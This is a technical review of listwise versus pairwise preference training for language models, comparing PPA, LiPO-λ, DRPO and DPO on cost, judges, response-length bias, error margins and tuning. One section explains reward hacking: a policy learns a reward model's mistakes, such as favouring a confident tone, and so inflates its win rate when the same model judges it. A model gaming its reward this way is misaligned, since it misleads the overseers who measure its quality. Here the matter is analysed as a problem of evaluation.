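Pairwise training can also benefit from a larger sample. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes a method that samples many responses to each prompt but trains DPO on only two of them. The preferred response is the best of the whole sample. The rejected one is the worst of five random draws, so it does not become more extreme as the sample grows. Larger samples produced better preferred responses and better models without adding training sequences. Comparing a listwise loss with DPO on a random pair therefore understates what DPO can do with the same sample.

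The same work found that the best choice of rejected response is about two standard deviations below the mean. If quality is normally distributed, the worst of nine responses is about 1.5 standard deviations below, so the single pair in the PPA study was a reasonable choice by that standard, although nine responses from several models may not follow a normal distribution.

### Sampling, labelling and training costs

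A longer list costs more at three stages: sampling the responses, labelling them and training on them.

The compute needed for sampling rises roughly in proportion to the number of responses, K. Processing the prompt only once gives a small saving. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes that further responses reuse the stored result and mainly add the compute needed to generate their own text. Zhao and colleagues avoided sampling by using responses from public datasets.

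The number of calls needed to label K responses to a prompt depends on the kind of reward model. A scoring model like ArmoRM needs K calls. A pairwise model needs K(K − 1)/2 calls to cover every pair, or twice as many if it compares each pair in both orders. Going from two responses to eight raises the number of calls from 2 to 8 with a scoring model, but from 1 to 28 with a pairwise model using one order per pair.

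Pairwise labelling can take more computation than training. In most of the LiPO experiments, an 11-billion-parameter reward model labelled responses for a policy with 770 million parameters. Comparing all 28 pairs of eight responses takes about 12 times as much computation as one pass of training on them, assuming that inputs are about equally long, that a training step takes as much computation as three forward passes, and that the reference model needs one more. Liu and colleagues had to label the responses only once, before training, and could reuse the labels for every loss. They suggest that future work could compare only some of the pairs and reconstruct the labels from those.

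Training also takes more compute as K grows, because the policy and the reference model must both process every response. Zhao and colleagues report the following training times for Qwen2-0.5B on four Nvidia V100 GPUs and Mistral-7B on 16.

| Policy | Responses per prompt | DPO | PPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 2 | 3 h 17 min | 3 h 24 min |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 4 | 4 h 10 min | 4 h 27 min |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 6 | 6 h 12 min | 6 h 31 min |
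| Qwen2-0.5B | 8 | 7 h 14 min | 7 h 23 min |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 3 h 28 min | not reported |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 12 h 38 min | 11 h 39 min |

Training with eight responses per prompt instead of two took 3.6 times as long for Mistral-7B (about 202 GPU-hours, up from 55) and 2.2 times as long for Qwen2-0.5B, where fixed overheads probably make up more of the total. Memory use hardly changed, at 92.4% of capacity for single-pair DPO and between 93.3% and 93.8% for the methods with eight responses. However, training software often reserves most of the available memory, so the methods' actual needs may differ by more than these percentages.

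The NDCG calculation adds little compute because it runs after the models have processed the eight responses and uses only one number for each, its implicit reward. PPA then works on an 8 × 8 grid, whatever the size of the model or the length of the responses. Fifty rounds of Sinkhorn scaling on that grid take roughly 10,000 arithmetic operations, while training a model with half a billion parameters on eight 500-token responses takes about 12 trillion.

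In a separate timing test, PPA's sorting step took 36.9 milliseconds per list, compared with 0.7 for DPO's pairwise calculation. Over 59,900 training lists, the difference adds up to 36 minutes of computation, or 9 minutes when four GPUs share the work. PPA also took 9 minutes longer than DPO in the Qwen2-0.5B runs. The match may be a coincidence, since PPA finished an hour sooner than DPO with Mistral-7B, and Zhao and colleagues warn that times vary randomly between runs.

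A developer would save more training time by shortening the list than by avoiding NDCG. With Qwen2-0.5B, SLiC trained on lists of four responses in 4 hours 14 minutes, 57% of the time PPA needed for lists of eight. SLiC's win rate was 0.46 points lower than PPA's under the pair-preference judge and 0.04 points higher under ArmoRM.

### More responses or more prompts

None of the three main studies tests whether the money spent on longer lists would be better spent on more prompts. The LiPO and PPA list-size experiments keep the number of prompts fixed, so a model trained on pairs is trained on a quarter as many responses as one trained on lists of eight. A test at equal budget would compare eight responses to each of N prompts with two responses to each of 4N prompts.

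| Cost | Eight responses, N prompts | Two responses, 4N prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to collect and process | N | 4N |
| Responses to sample | 8N | 8N |
| Calls to a scoring model | 8N | 8N |
| Comparisons by a pairwise model | 28N | 4N |
| Sequences in one pass of training | 8N | 8N |

Neither one ranked list of eight responses nor four separate pairs has an obvious advantage. Eight responses can be ranked in 40,320 orders, so a full ranking can carry up to 15.3 bits of information, while the four pairs carry at most 4 bits. But the pairs cover four prompts instead of one, which should help the model generalise.

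*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* gives a formula for a simpler problem, estimating a model's average reward as accurately as possible. Let c_prompt be the cost of processing a new prompt and c_response the cost of generating a response. With N prompts and K responses to each, the total cost is N(c_prompt + K·c_response). The variance of the estimate is (V_prompt + V_response/K)/N, where V_prompt measures how much the average reward differs between prompts and V_response how much rewards differ between responses to the same prompt. For a fixed cost, the variance is lowest when

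K = √[(c_prompt / c_response) × (V_response / V_prompt)],

or when K is 1, if the formula gives less than that. Eight responses are the best choice only if the two ratios multiply to 64. That is unlikely when computing is the only cost, because generating a response usually costs more than reading a prompt. It is more plausible when people have to write the prompts. The formula is only a rough guide for preference training, which needs at least two responses to a prompt and learns from the differences between them.

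Longer lists did better in the experiment that comes closest to an equal-budget test. In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) kept the total number of labelled responses fixed and varied the number per prompt. They added two responses, written by the models Curie and Alpaca, to each pair in Anthropic's dialogue data. One reward model ranked the responses and a different one scored the trained models. Every run had 4,000 training steps. The table gives the average scores for a budget of 48,000 responses.

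| Method and model | 24,000 prompts × 2 | 16,000 prompts × 3 | 12,000 prompts × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, OPT-1.3B | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| PRO, LLaMA-7B | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| Fine-tuning on the best response, OPT-1.3B | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| Fine-tuning on the best response, LLaMA-7B | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |

Longer lists scored higher in all four rows. With a budget of 6,000 responses, lists of four also scored higher than pairs in every case, by 1.25 to 2.15 points. GPT-4's comparisons of the LLaMA-7B models gave the same result.

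The rows for ordinary fine-tuning suggest why. That method trains only on the top response to each prompt, yet across both budgets it gained an average of 1.7 points when lists grew to four responses, compared with 2.0 for PRO, the listwise loss. Most of the improvement probably came from a better top response. The best of four is likely to beat the best of two, and Alpaca or Curie may also have written better answers than those in the original data. The experiment therefore supports sampling more responses, but provides little evidence on whether to train on all of them.

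In two reports on larger DPO datasets, adding new prompts helped more than adding response pairs for the same prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, describes DPO datasets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs, built from the same UltraFeedback prompts with four responses each. Four responses make six pairs, so the largest dataset contains nearly every possible pair and resembles all-pairs DPO with lists of four. The extra pairs brought no significant gain, and results fell slightly on AlpacaEval, the reading test DROP and the arithmetic test GSM8K. Adding unique prompts improved results. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, likewise reports that repeating prompts with different responses did not necessarily improve DPO and that unique prompts were more effective.

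This is hard to reconcile with the PPA results, in which all-pairs DPO gained 2.5 points under the pair-preference judge when lists grew from two responses to four, but the training procedures differ. In the Tulu datasets, each pair is a separate example, so six times as many pairs means six times as many training examples and more risk of overfitting. The Tulu comparisons also use unequal budgets, because every new prompt requires new text and labels, while another pair drawn from four existing responses requires neither.

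### Evidence from online reinforcement learning

Since late 2025, researchers have studied the same trade-off in online reinforcement learning, where the model writes new responses throughout training. Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each problem and compares each response's reward with the group average. In mathematics, the reward usually records only whether the answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't provide a detailed ranking. The results are therefore indirect evidence about NDCG-based losses.

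Small groups of responses often do nearly as well as large ones. Wu (2025), in *It Takes Two*, reports that GRPO with two responses per prompt kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16, using 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports essentially the same performance curves for 8, 16, 24 and 32 responses per prompt, with the number of prompts reduced to keep the batch size fixed.

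Another way to reduce training compute is to sample many responses but train on only some of them. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) describes a method that keeps the subset whose rewards vary most. It reached 99% of GRPO's peak performance 1.7 to 3.0 times faster than GRPO did. Choosing a single pair for DPO from a large sample likewise avoids training on every response.

Larger groups of responses can improve results when the sampling budget is big enough. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test how best to divide that budget between problems per batch, responses per problem and training updates. The best number of responses per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it levelled off at 512 on easier problems and at a lower number on harder ones. On the easier problems, the number of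 responses changed the final reward by up to 9.2%, compared with 1.9% for the number of problems per batch. On the harder ones, the two effects were similar, at 3.1% and 2.2%.

The best number of responses per problem also depended on the size of the training set. It fell from 512 to 256 when the set had 500 problems instead of 6,000, and going higher led to overfitting. Cheng and colleagues suggest using more problems and fewer responses per problem when training cannot make several passes through the same problems. The larger PPA models were trained for only one pass through their data, so if this advice carries over to offline preference training, more prompts might have helped them more than longer lists.

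## How results change with the judge

The usefulness of a longer list depends on the quality of its labels. In the main experiments of all three studies, a reward model supplied the labels and later judged the trained models. A policy can therefore achieve a higher win rate by learning the reward model's mistakes. All three studies also used other judges, which agree on some comparisons and differ sharply on others.

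### When one model labels and judges

Suppose a reward model slightly overvalues a confident tone. It gives confident responses higher labels, so training makes the policy's responses more confident. This effect, usually called reward hacking, raises the win rate when the same reward model is the judge, though people may see no difference.

A simple calculation shows how much the model that labelled the training data could exaggerate a gain. If each label is the response's true quality plus an unrelated error, and the two vary equally, then responses labelled one point above average are, on average, only half a point above average in quality. A policy that learns to write such responses improves by half a point. The reward model that produced the labels would score the improvement as a full point, but a judge with unrelated errors would score it as about half a point.

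Liu and colleagues used the same reward model to label the responses, select a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model being trained) from each training run, and judge the result. They kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate under the reward model, but this checkpoint may come later in training than the one people would like best. This applies to all seven losses, though it probably most helps those that fit the labels closely.

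The LiPO paper added PaLM 2 as a judge to guard against this problem, on the grounds that PaLM 2 had not learned from the reward model's training data. If LiPO-λ gained partly by fitting the reward model's errors, its lead over DPO should be larger under the reward model than under PaLM 2. In percentage points, the lead is larger in only one of the four comparisons. But a one-point gap means more at a win rate of 97% than at 69%, so the odds of winning (wins divided by losses) give a fairer comparison.

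| Policy and task | Odds under reward model, DPO → LiPO-λ | Increase | Odds under PaLM 2, DPO → LiPO-λ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, TL;DR | 7.7 → 9.6 | 25% | 2.04 → 2.15 | 5% |
| T5-large, AnthropicHH | 10.2 → 12.5 | 22% | 0.81 → 0.92 | 13% |
| T5-XXL, TL;DR | 25.5 → 36.3 | 43% | 4.68 → 5.17 | 11% |
| T5-XXL, AnthropicHH | 38.7 → 56.8 | 47% | 2.21 → 2.31 | 5% |

The increase is larger under the reward model in every row. Reward hacking would produce this pattern, but so would more random error in PaLM 2's judgements, which would pull all win rates towards 50% and shrink the differences between methods. Either way, the PaLM 2 results are the safer guide to how much LiPO-λ helps.

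In the DRPO study, DRPO's lead over all-pairs DPO was also smaller when the judge was GPT-4 rather than the reward model that labelled the data. The lead fell from 12.7 points to 8.9 with the smaller policy, and from 15.6 to 12.9 with the larger one.

The PPA study used ArmoRM both to label the training data and to judge the results. Zhao and colleagues added other judges because the trained models might overfit to ArmoRM. One of these judges, a pair-preference model, may share some of ArmoRM's errors, because both come from the open-source project RLHFlow and build on Llama3-8B. GPT-4 Turbo is a better check because it comes from a different developer.

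PPA does not seem to benefit from ArmoRM's double role. Its performance relative to all-pairs DPO is about the same under both reward models and better on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge.

With Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B, GPT-4 Turbo scores PPA much more favourably than the reward models do. ApproxNDCG, the other NDCG loss in the study, is a more extreme case. With Mistral-7B and β at 0.1, it had the highest AlpacaEval win rate of the eight methods tested at that setting (82.50%) and the lowest under ArmoRM (69.21%). Response length is a plausible explanation for these differences, but AlpacaEval also uses different prompts, so the judge may not be the only cause.

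### PPA in direct matchups

Most of PPA's results compare each method with the SFT model, so they compare PPA with DPO only indirectly. Zhao and colleagues also compare PPA's outputs directly with those of three other methods. The table gives PPA's win rates in percent.

| Judge | Against SFT model | Against DPO | Against LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-preference model | 70.5 | 55.4 | 54.5 |
| ArmoRM | 68.9 | 55.2 | 57.0 |
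| GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval) | 72.4 | 59.6 | 51.7 |
| People | 68.0 | 55.0 | 54.0 |

PPA wins every direct matchup under every judge, a more consistent result than the indirect comparisons give. Direct and indirect comparisons can disagree even with the same judge. For example, the SFT model's responses might always score 5, while method A scores 6 on 85% of prompts and 4 on the rest, and method B scores 8 on 80% of prompts and 4 on the rest. A would then have the higher win rate against the SFT model, 85% to 80%, but B would beat A on 80% of prompts in a direct comparison.

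Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation for Mistral-7B, where PPA trails all-pairs DPO, SLiC and ListMLE under ArmoRM, but they report that it can beat them in direct comparisons. They observe that PPA shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards and leaves fewer responses with low scores. The higher scores at the top fit the explanation, but having fewer low scores should, if anything, also have raised PPA's win rate against the SFT model.

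Zhao and colleagues do not state which form of DPO they used in the matchups. It was most likely the all-pairs version, which they call simply "DPO" in the paper's analysis of training costs. The distinction matters because a win over single-pair DPO could reflect PPA's longer lists rather than its loss function.

The paper does not name the policy either, and the win rates against the SFT model match none of its other results. For example, the pair-preference model's 70.5% falls between its figures for Qwen2-0.5B and Llama3.1-8B in the main comparisons. The matchups therefore can't be tied to a particular model size.

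For the human evaluation, 20 raters recruited through Prolific each compared 15 randomly selected pairs of outputs, for a total of 300 comparisons across the three matchups. If these were split equally, each matchup had 100 comparisons and a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. PPA's win rate could then be from about 45% to 65% against DPO and from 44% to 64% against LiPO-λ. Only its win rate against the SFT model is clearly above 50%.

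Confirming a lead this small would take a much larger study. If PPA's true win rate against DPO is 55%, about 780 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The numbers also imply that only one person judged each pair, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

Zhao and colleagues write that the human results confirm that the reward models are consistent with human judgements. The human win rates are within 5 points of every automatic one, but with a margin of 10 points, the study could easily have missed a 5-point disagreement. Its results are compatible with the automatic judges being right about PPA, but are not strong evidence for it.

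### The LiPO human study

Liu and colleagues ran a different kind of human evaluation. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw three responses to the same prompt, one each from all-pairs DPO, list-MLE and LiPO-λ. The responses appeared in random order without model names. Raters scored the quality of each response from 1 to 5 and chose the best, or said they had no preference. Three people judged each item, and a majority vote decided the winner.

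The table gives the percentage of items on which each method won, with the average quality rating in brackets.

| Policy and task | All-pairs DPO | List-MLE | LiPO-λ | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, TL;DR | 19 (3.63) | 16 (3.67) | 40 (3.80) | 25 |
| T5-large, AnthropicHH | 20 (3.66) | 20 (3.66) | 27 (3.72) | 33 |
| T5-XXL, TL;DR | 25 (3.86) | 19 (3.81) | 27 (3.90) | 29 |

These percentages can't be compared directly with win rates against a reference text. A method as good as its opponent has a win rate of 50%, but in a three-way choice where a quarter of the items have no winner, three equally good methods would each get 25%. LiPO-λ's 40% on TL;DR is therefore a strong result, although 40% would be a poor win rate. The opponents also differ, since LiPO-λ's 68.26% under PaLM 2 is how often its summaries beat the reference summaries, which were not part of the human study.

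A three-way choice can also exaggerate a lead by splitting votes between similar responses. Suppose LiPO-λ and DPO each write the better response on half the prompts, and a third method writes nearly the same responses as DPO. On the prompts where DPO beats LiPO-λ, raters split their votes evenly between DPO and the third method, so LiPO-λ gets 50% of all votes and the other two get 25% each. LiPO-λ then seems twice as good as DPO, although the two would tie in a direct comparison.

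This may have happened to some extent. All-pairs DPO and list-MLE have very similar automatic scores on TL;DR, and in the AnthropicHH example that Liu and colleagues print, all three responses open with the same sentence and make much the same point. The quality ratings avoid this problem because raters score each response separately. LiPO-λ also beats DPO on these ratings, by 0.17 points on TL;DR with T5-large, 0.06 on AnthropicHH and 0.04 on TL;DR with T5-XXL. The preference for LiPO-λ is therefore probably real on TL;DR with T5-large, but all these gaps are small on a five-point scale.

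Liu and colleagues do not give the number of items. For the main TL;DR study, they report that 50 raters completed a median of 24.5 tasks each. If the average was close to the median, three judgements per item would imply about 400 items. LiPO-λ's 21-point lead over DPO would then have a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The other two leads are less secure. The 7-point lead on AnthropicHH would need at least 365 items to be statistically significant at the 95% level, and the 2-point lead with T5-XXL would need about 5,000. Liu and colleagues present the T5-XXL study as a check on the gains with the larger policy, but it is better read as a near tie between LiPO-λ and DPO.

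Human and automatic evaluations also differ on where LiPO-λ helps most. With T5-large as the policy, its lead in human evaluation was much larger on TL;DR than on AnthropicHH, but its lead under PaLM 2 was 1.2 points on TL;DR and 3.1 on AnthropicHH. With T5-XXL, the human-evaluated lead on TL;DR almost disappeared, while the lead under PaLM 2 rose slightly to 1.4 points.

This disagreement may arise partly because PaLM 2 and the human judges made different comparisons. PaLM 2 judged only whether each summary was better than the reference text, so two summaries that both beat it count equally, even if one is much better. People compared the methods' outputs directly and could notice the difference. This would help explain why the lead was large with human judges and small with PaLM 2, but not why the lead with human judges shrank for the larger policy.

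### Response length

Automatic judges often prefer longer responses, as GPT-4 did in the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues. A training method that makes responses longer can therefore win more often without making them more useful.

Zhao and colleagues report average response lengths on AlpacaEval, but do not state the unit or which policy they measured. Their sample responses suggest that the unit is characters. The table lists the lengths beside the win rates for Mistral-7B, sorted by length.

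| Method | Average length | AlpacaEval win rate | ArmoRM win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 828 | – | – |
| Single-pair DPO | 877 | 74.75 | 70.66 |
| SLiC | 1,023 | 83.27 | 83.46 |
| ListMLE | 1,041 | 83.46 | 83.61 |
| All-pairs DPO | 1,054 | 82.79 | 83.31 |
| DPO, best against each other response | 1,096 | 86.69 | 82.37 |
| PPA | 1,120 | 87.54 | 83.05 |
| LiPO-λ | 1,140 | 86.13 | 82.52 |
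| ApproxNDCG | 1,284 | 85.80 | 74.64 |

Every method produces longer responses than the SFT model, from 6% longer for single-pair DPO to 55% longer for ApproxNDCG. On AlpacaEval, the four methods with the longest responses all score higher than the other four. Under ArmoRM, those four all score below SLiC, ListMLE and all-pairs DPO. ApproxNDCG is far behind under ArmoRM but competitive on AlpacaEval. This pattern is what to expect if GPT-4 Turbo gives longer responses higher scores and ArmoRM does not.

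Length probably explains only part of PPA's lead, though. PPA's responses are 6% longer than those of all-pairs DPO, and PPA beats LiPO-λ and ApproxNDCG on AlpacaEval with shorter responses than either. In a linear fit across the eight methods, length accounts for 1.9 points of PPA's 4.75-point lead over all-pairs DPO. Excluding single-pair DPO, whose responses are unusually short, reduces this to 0.8 points.

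Even that estimate assumes that the lengths come from Mistral-7B. If they come from Qwen2-0.5B, the case for a length effect is much weaker, because that policy's AlpacaEval win rates barely correlate with the lengths (0.1, compared with 0.8 for Mistral-7B).

In the direct matchups, GPT-4 Turbo gave PPA a larger win over DPO than the other judges did (59.6%, against 55.0% to 55.4%) and a smaller one over LiPO-λ (51.7%, against 54.0% to 57.0%). This may reflect a preference for length, because PPA writes slightly more than all-pairs DPO and slightly less than LiPO-λ. However, GPT-4 Turbo's two win rates differ by about 8 points, which is a lot for such small differences in length, and some of the gap may be chance.

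In one of the paper's examples, the models were asked who Larry Page is. The SFT model wrote about 80 words and PPA about 200, with much more biographical detail. GPT-4 Turbo preferred PPA's answer, even though it describes Page as the current chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, a post he left in 2019. The answers from all the other preference-trained models also described him as still running Alphabet or Google, and only the SFT model's answer avoided this mistake. A single example that Zhao and colleagues chose to display proves little, but it shows how a judge can reward detail without checking it.

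AlpacaEval has a length-controlled win rate to correct for this bias. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

log-odds of a win = model term + prompt term + length term.

The model term measures how good the model is relative to its opponent. The prompt term accounts for some instructions being harder for one model than for another, and the length term depends on the difference in length between the two responses. The controlled win rate is the regression's prediction with the length term set to zero, as if both responses were equally long.

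Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, and longer responses account for 0.30 of that. Removing the length term leaves 0.11, or a win rate of about 53%. The correction is imperfect because a longer response can be better, for example when it covers more of the question, and the regression doesn't separate useful detail from padding.

Zhao and colleagues do not mention length control, so their AlpacaEval scores are almost certainly raw win rates. That matters more than usual here because the opponent is the SFT model, which writes the shortest responses in the table. A length-controlled comparison of PPA with all-pairs DPO would better test whether GPT-4 Turbo's preference for PPA reflects quality.

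The DRPO study reports length-adjusted scores for Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2.0. The adjustment increased DRPO's lead over DPO from 7.1 points to 11.4 and its lead over LiPO-λ from 0.7 to 1.2, so longer responses don't explain DRPO's advantage on that benchmark.

Liu and colleagues report no response lengths, so we can't directly check whether length affected LiPO-λ's results. The worked examples in PaLM 2's prompt give some reason for concern, because the longer response wins in all three dialogue examples. In one, the winning response lists uses for a sweet spice mix, repeats one of them and includes risotto among the curries, yet the explanation given for its win is that its suggestions are specific and diverse. The summary examples don't consistently favour the longer response, and several of their explanations list concision as a strength.

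PaLM 2's examples were therefore more likely to make it favour longer responses on AnthropicHH than on TL;DR. LiPO-λ's largest lead with PaLM 2 as judge was on AnthropicHH, with T5-large, and longer responses could account for some of it. But with T5-XXL, its lead on the same task and with the same judge was only 1.0 point, so the examples alone do not guarantee a large lead.

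## Error margins, tuning and reruns by other groups

Even with an ideal judge, small differences in win rate would be uncertain, because a method can score higher if the test prompts happened to suit it, one training run turned out well, or the team tuned it more thoroughly than the methods it was compared with. All three matter for PPA, whose leads over all-pairs DPO are mostly below 2 points. Other groups' runs of LiPO-λ further test the claims for NDCG-based losses.

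### Margins for PPA's lead

With Qwen2-0.5B under the pair-preference judge, PPA has a win rate of 64.25% and all-pairs DPO has 63.82%. Each figure has a standard error of 1.08 points, using the usual formula for a proportion with 1,968 prompts. If the two results are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.08² + 1.08²) = 1.53 points, and the 95% margin is 3.0 points. PPA's lead of 0.43 points is about a seventh of that margin.

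The same calculation gives the following margins for PPA's other results.

| Policy | Judge or benchmark | PPA minus all-pairs DPO | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Pair-preference | +0.43 | ±3.0 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | ArmoRM | +0.82 | ±3.0 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | AlpacaEval | +4.41 | ±4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Pair-preference | −0.36 | ±2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | ArmoRM | −0.26 | ±2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval | +4.75 | ±3.5 |
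| Llama3.1-8B | Pair-preference | +1.38 | ±2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | ArmoRM | +1.19 | ±2.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B | AlpacaEval | +1.68 | ±4.8 |

Only the AlpacaEval result for Mistral-7B is larger than its error margin. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would appear about 7 times in 1,000. But the table has nine comparisons, so the chance of at least one such gap would be up to 6.5%. On MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, the margin for Qwen2-0.5B is about 15 points (or 11 if the two turns of each question count as separate comparisons), so this benchmark can't distinguish the two methods.

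Confirming a lead of 0.43 points with independent results would take about 96,000 prompts. The lead may be real, but the test was too small to detect it reliably.

Liu and colleagues published bootstrap intervals for the automatic win rates in their main comparison. A bootstrap redraws the test prompts at random many times, allowing repeats, and records how much the win rate varies. For the summarisation task, with the smaller policy and PaLM 2 as judge, the intervals are about ±1.1 points, roughly half the ±2.1 points for PPA with 1,968 prompts. Zhao and colleagues published no intervals for their automatic win rates.

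### What paired results could add

As with the LiPO results, the error margins in the table are probably too wide, because both models answer the same prompts and are compared against the same SFT responses. Prompts on which both win or both lose don't affect the gap between the two models.

Let b be the share of prompts on which PPA wins and DPO loses, and c the share on which DPO wins and PPA loses. The gap in win rates is b − c, and its standard error over n prompts is

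√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n].

The margin therefore depends on how often the two methods get different results. The margins above assume unrelated results, which would differ on 46% of the 1,968 test prompts and 48% of the AlpacaEval prompts. The next table gives the margins if the results differ less often.

| Prompts with different results | Margin on the pair-preference gap (0.43) | Margin on the AlpacaEval gap (4.41) |
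|---|---|---|
| 46% and 48% (unrelated) | ±3.0 | ±4.8 |
| 30% | ±2.4 | ±3.8 |
| 20% | ±2.0 | ±3.1 |
| 10% | ±1.4 | ±2.2 |

A paired test, which compares the two methods prompt by prompt, could change whether the 4.41-point gap on AlpacaEval is statistically significant. The gap would be significant if the methods got different results on fewer than about 41% of the prompts. This requires a correlation of only about 0.15 between their results, which is likely for two models with the same starting point and training data.

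A paired test is very unlikely to make the 0.43-point gap in the pair-preference result significant. The two models' outcomes could differ on at most about 18 of the 1,968 prompts, and two separately trained models would almost certainly differ on more.

Zhao and colleagues do not report results for individual prompts, but they say their models and datasets are public, so another group could regenerate the responses and calculate the paired margins.

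### Variation between training runs

Neither kind of margin shows whether PPA would win again if the team retrained both models. A new random seed changes the order of the training examples, and small numerical differences can also alter training slightly.

The PPA paper lists only one seed, 42, in the settings for the two larger policies. It gives one result for each method and setting, and reports no averages over several seeds.

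ListMLE and DPO are the same loss for lists of two, so the differences between their results at that length give a rough idea of the variation. Under the pair-preference judge, they differ by 0.61 points at a β of 0.1 and by 0.10 at 0.05. Under ArmoRM, they differ by 0.15 and 0.51. The root mean square of these four differences is 0.4 points, about the same as PPA's pair-preference lead with eight responses.

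This estimate is crude because the four differences come from only two pairs of runs. If those runs shared a seed, changing it would probably add variation. On the other hand, Zhao and colleagues mention that ListMLE can have numerical errors in low-precision training, which may account for some of the differences.

If win rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between one run of PPA and one of DPO would have a margin of error of 1.4 points from that variation alone. Reducing this margin to below 0.43 points would take 11 runs of each method.

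In the PPA paper, Zhao and colleagues also tested PPA with the label itself as the gain, in place of the exponential gain. The pair-preference win rate fell from 64.25% to 63.49%. They describe the choice of gain as having no significant effect on performance, which is reasonable, but the 0.76-point drop is larger than PPA's lead over all-pairs DPO. With the simpler gain, PPA would have trailed by 0.33 points.

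### How the ranking changes with β

Zhao and colleagues tried four values of β with Qwen2-0.5B, with the following win rates under the pair-preference judge.

| β | Single-pair DPO | All-pairs DPO | SLiC | LiPO-λ | PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.59 | 61.18 | 59.30 | 54.52 | 59.58 |
| 0.05 | 57.24 | 62.12 | 63.31 | 60.77 | 63.92 |
| 0.1 | 60.75 | 63.82 | 62.68 | 62.30 | 64.25 |
| 0.5 | 58.97 | 56.12 | 55.23 | 57.72 | 58.41 |

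Of the eight methods tested, all-pairs DPO scores highest at 0.01, PPA at 0.05 and 0.1, and single-pair DPO at 0.5, although single-pair DPO learns from only two responses per prompt. The same methods lead when ArmoRM is used for scoring, except at 0.05, where SLiC scores 0.61 points higher than PPA.

PPA's lead over all-pairs DPO is −1.60, 1.80, 0.43 and 2.29 points as β rises. PPA scores higher at three of the four values, and by more than the headline figure at two of them. Part of PPA's appeal may be that it is less sensitive to β. Moving from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers its score by 0.33 points and that of all-pairs DPO by 1.70.

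The effect of tuning is clearer with Mistral-7B. At a β of 0.1, a common default for DPO, PPA leads all-pairs DPO by 3.91 points under the pair-preference judge, 3.23 under ArmoRM and 3.42 on AlpacaEval. The first lead has a margin of ±2.4, so chance in the choice of prompts would not easily explain it. At a β of 0.05, both methods do better, but the first two leads disappear and the third grows to 4.75. A team that had used the default for every method could have reported a clear win under all three judges. To their credit, Zhao and colleagues tuned the baseline and reported the results at each β, but they give no such breakdown for Llama3.1-8B, where PPA's lead is most consistent.

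### How the team chose its settings

The main comparison uses each method's best β. The paper lists training and test sets but no validation set, and it describes the settings as those that gave the best performance. The team therefore seems to have chosen settings by the same scores that it reports, which favours settings that scored well by chance. If four settings were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the four scores would be about 0.5 points too high on average.

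Most of this bias cancels when every method gets the same number of attempts, but PPA got more. Zhao and colleagues also searched over PPA's temperature τ. Raising τ has the same effect as lowering β, so this search effectively tried more values of β, while all-pairs DPO had only four. The paper shows a similar equivalence for ApproxNDCG, whose accuracy depends on the product of α and β.

PPA's main version uses the standard gain and discount from web search, so the team didn't need to tune them. Its small lead over all-pairs DPO under the pair-preference judge depends on this standard form. In the paper's ablation, all five variants that change the gain, the discount or the number of ranks that count score below all-pairs DPO under the same judge.

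All training used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, taken from a public set of training recipes. Using the same rate for every method may not be fair, because losses with different shapes may work best at different rates. AdamW compensates for differences in the overall scale of the losses but not for differences in shape, such as PPA's smaller gradients on pairs that are far out of order.

The best learning rate can also be far from the one in a standard recipe. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, tried three rates for preference training on models of similar size and settled on 8 × 10⁻⁶, 16 times higher. This shows how wide a search may need to be, but not that PPA's rate was wrong, because they had much less data.

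### Two reruns of LiPO-λ

The PPA paper also independently tests LiPO-λ, under the name LambdaRank. Both LiPO-λ and all-pairs DPO are baselines there, so the team had no stake in which of the two did better. This comparison is therefore more neutral than LiPO's original results or PPA's results for its own method. The table gives LiPO-λ's lead over all-pairs DPO in percentage points.

| Policy | Pair-preference | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval | Other benchmark |
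|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | −1.52 | −1.50 | +1.49 | +2.18 (MT-Bench) |
| Mistral-7B | −0.23 | −0.79 | +3.34 | +7.50 (MT-Bench) |
| Llama3.1-8B | −1.16 | −1.65 | +0.74 | −1.95 (Arena-Hard) |

LiPO-λ trails all-pairs DPO with all three policies under both reward models, but leads with all three on AlpacaEval. Under the pair-preference judge, for example, LiPO-λ scores 62.30% and all-pairs DPO 63.82% with Qwen2-0.5B. With Llama3.1-8B, they score 71.80% and 72.96%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, LiPO-λ won every automatic comparison.

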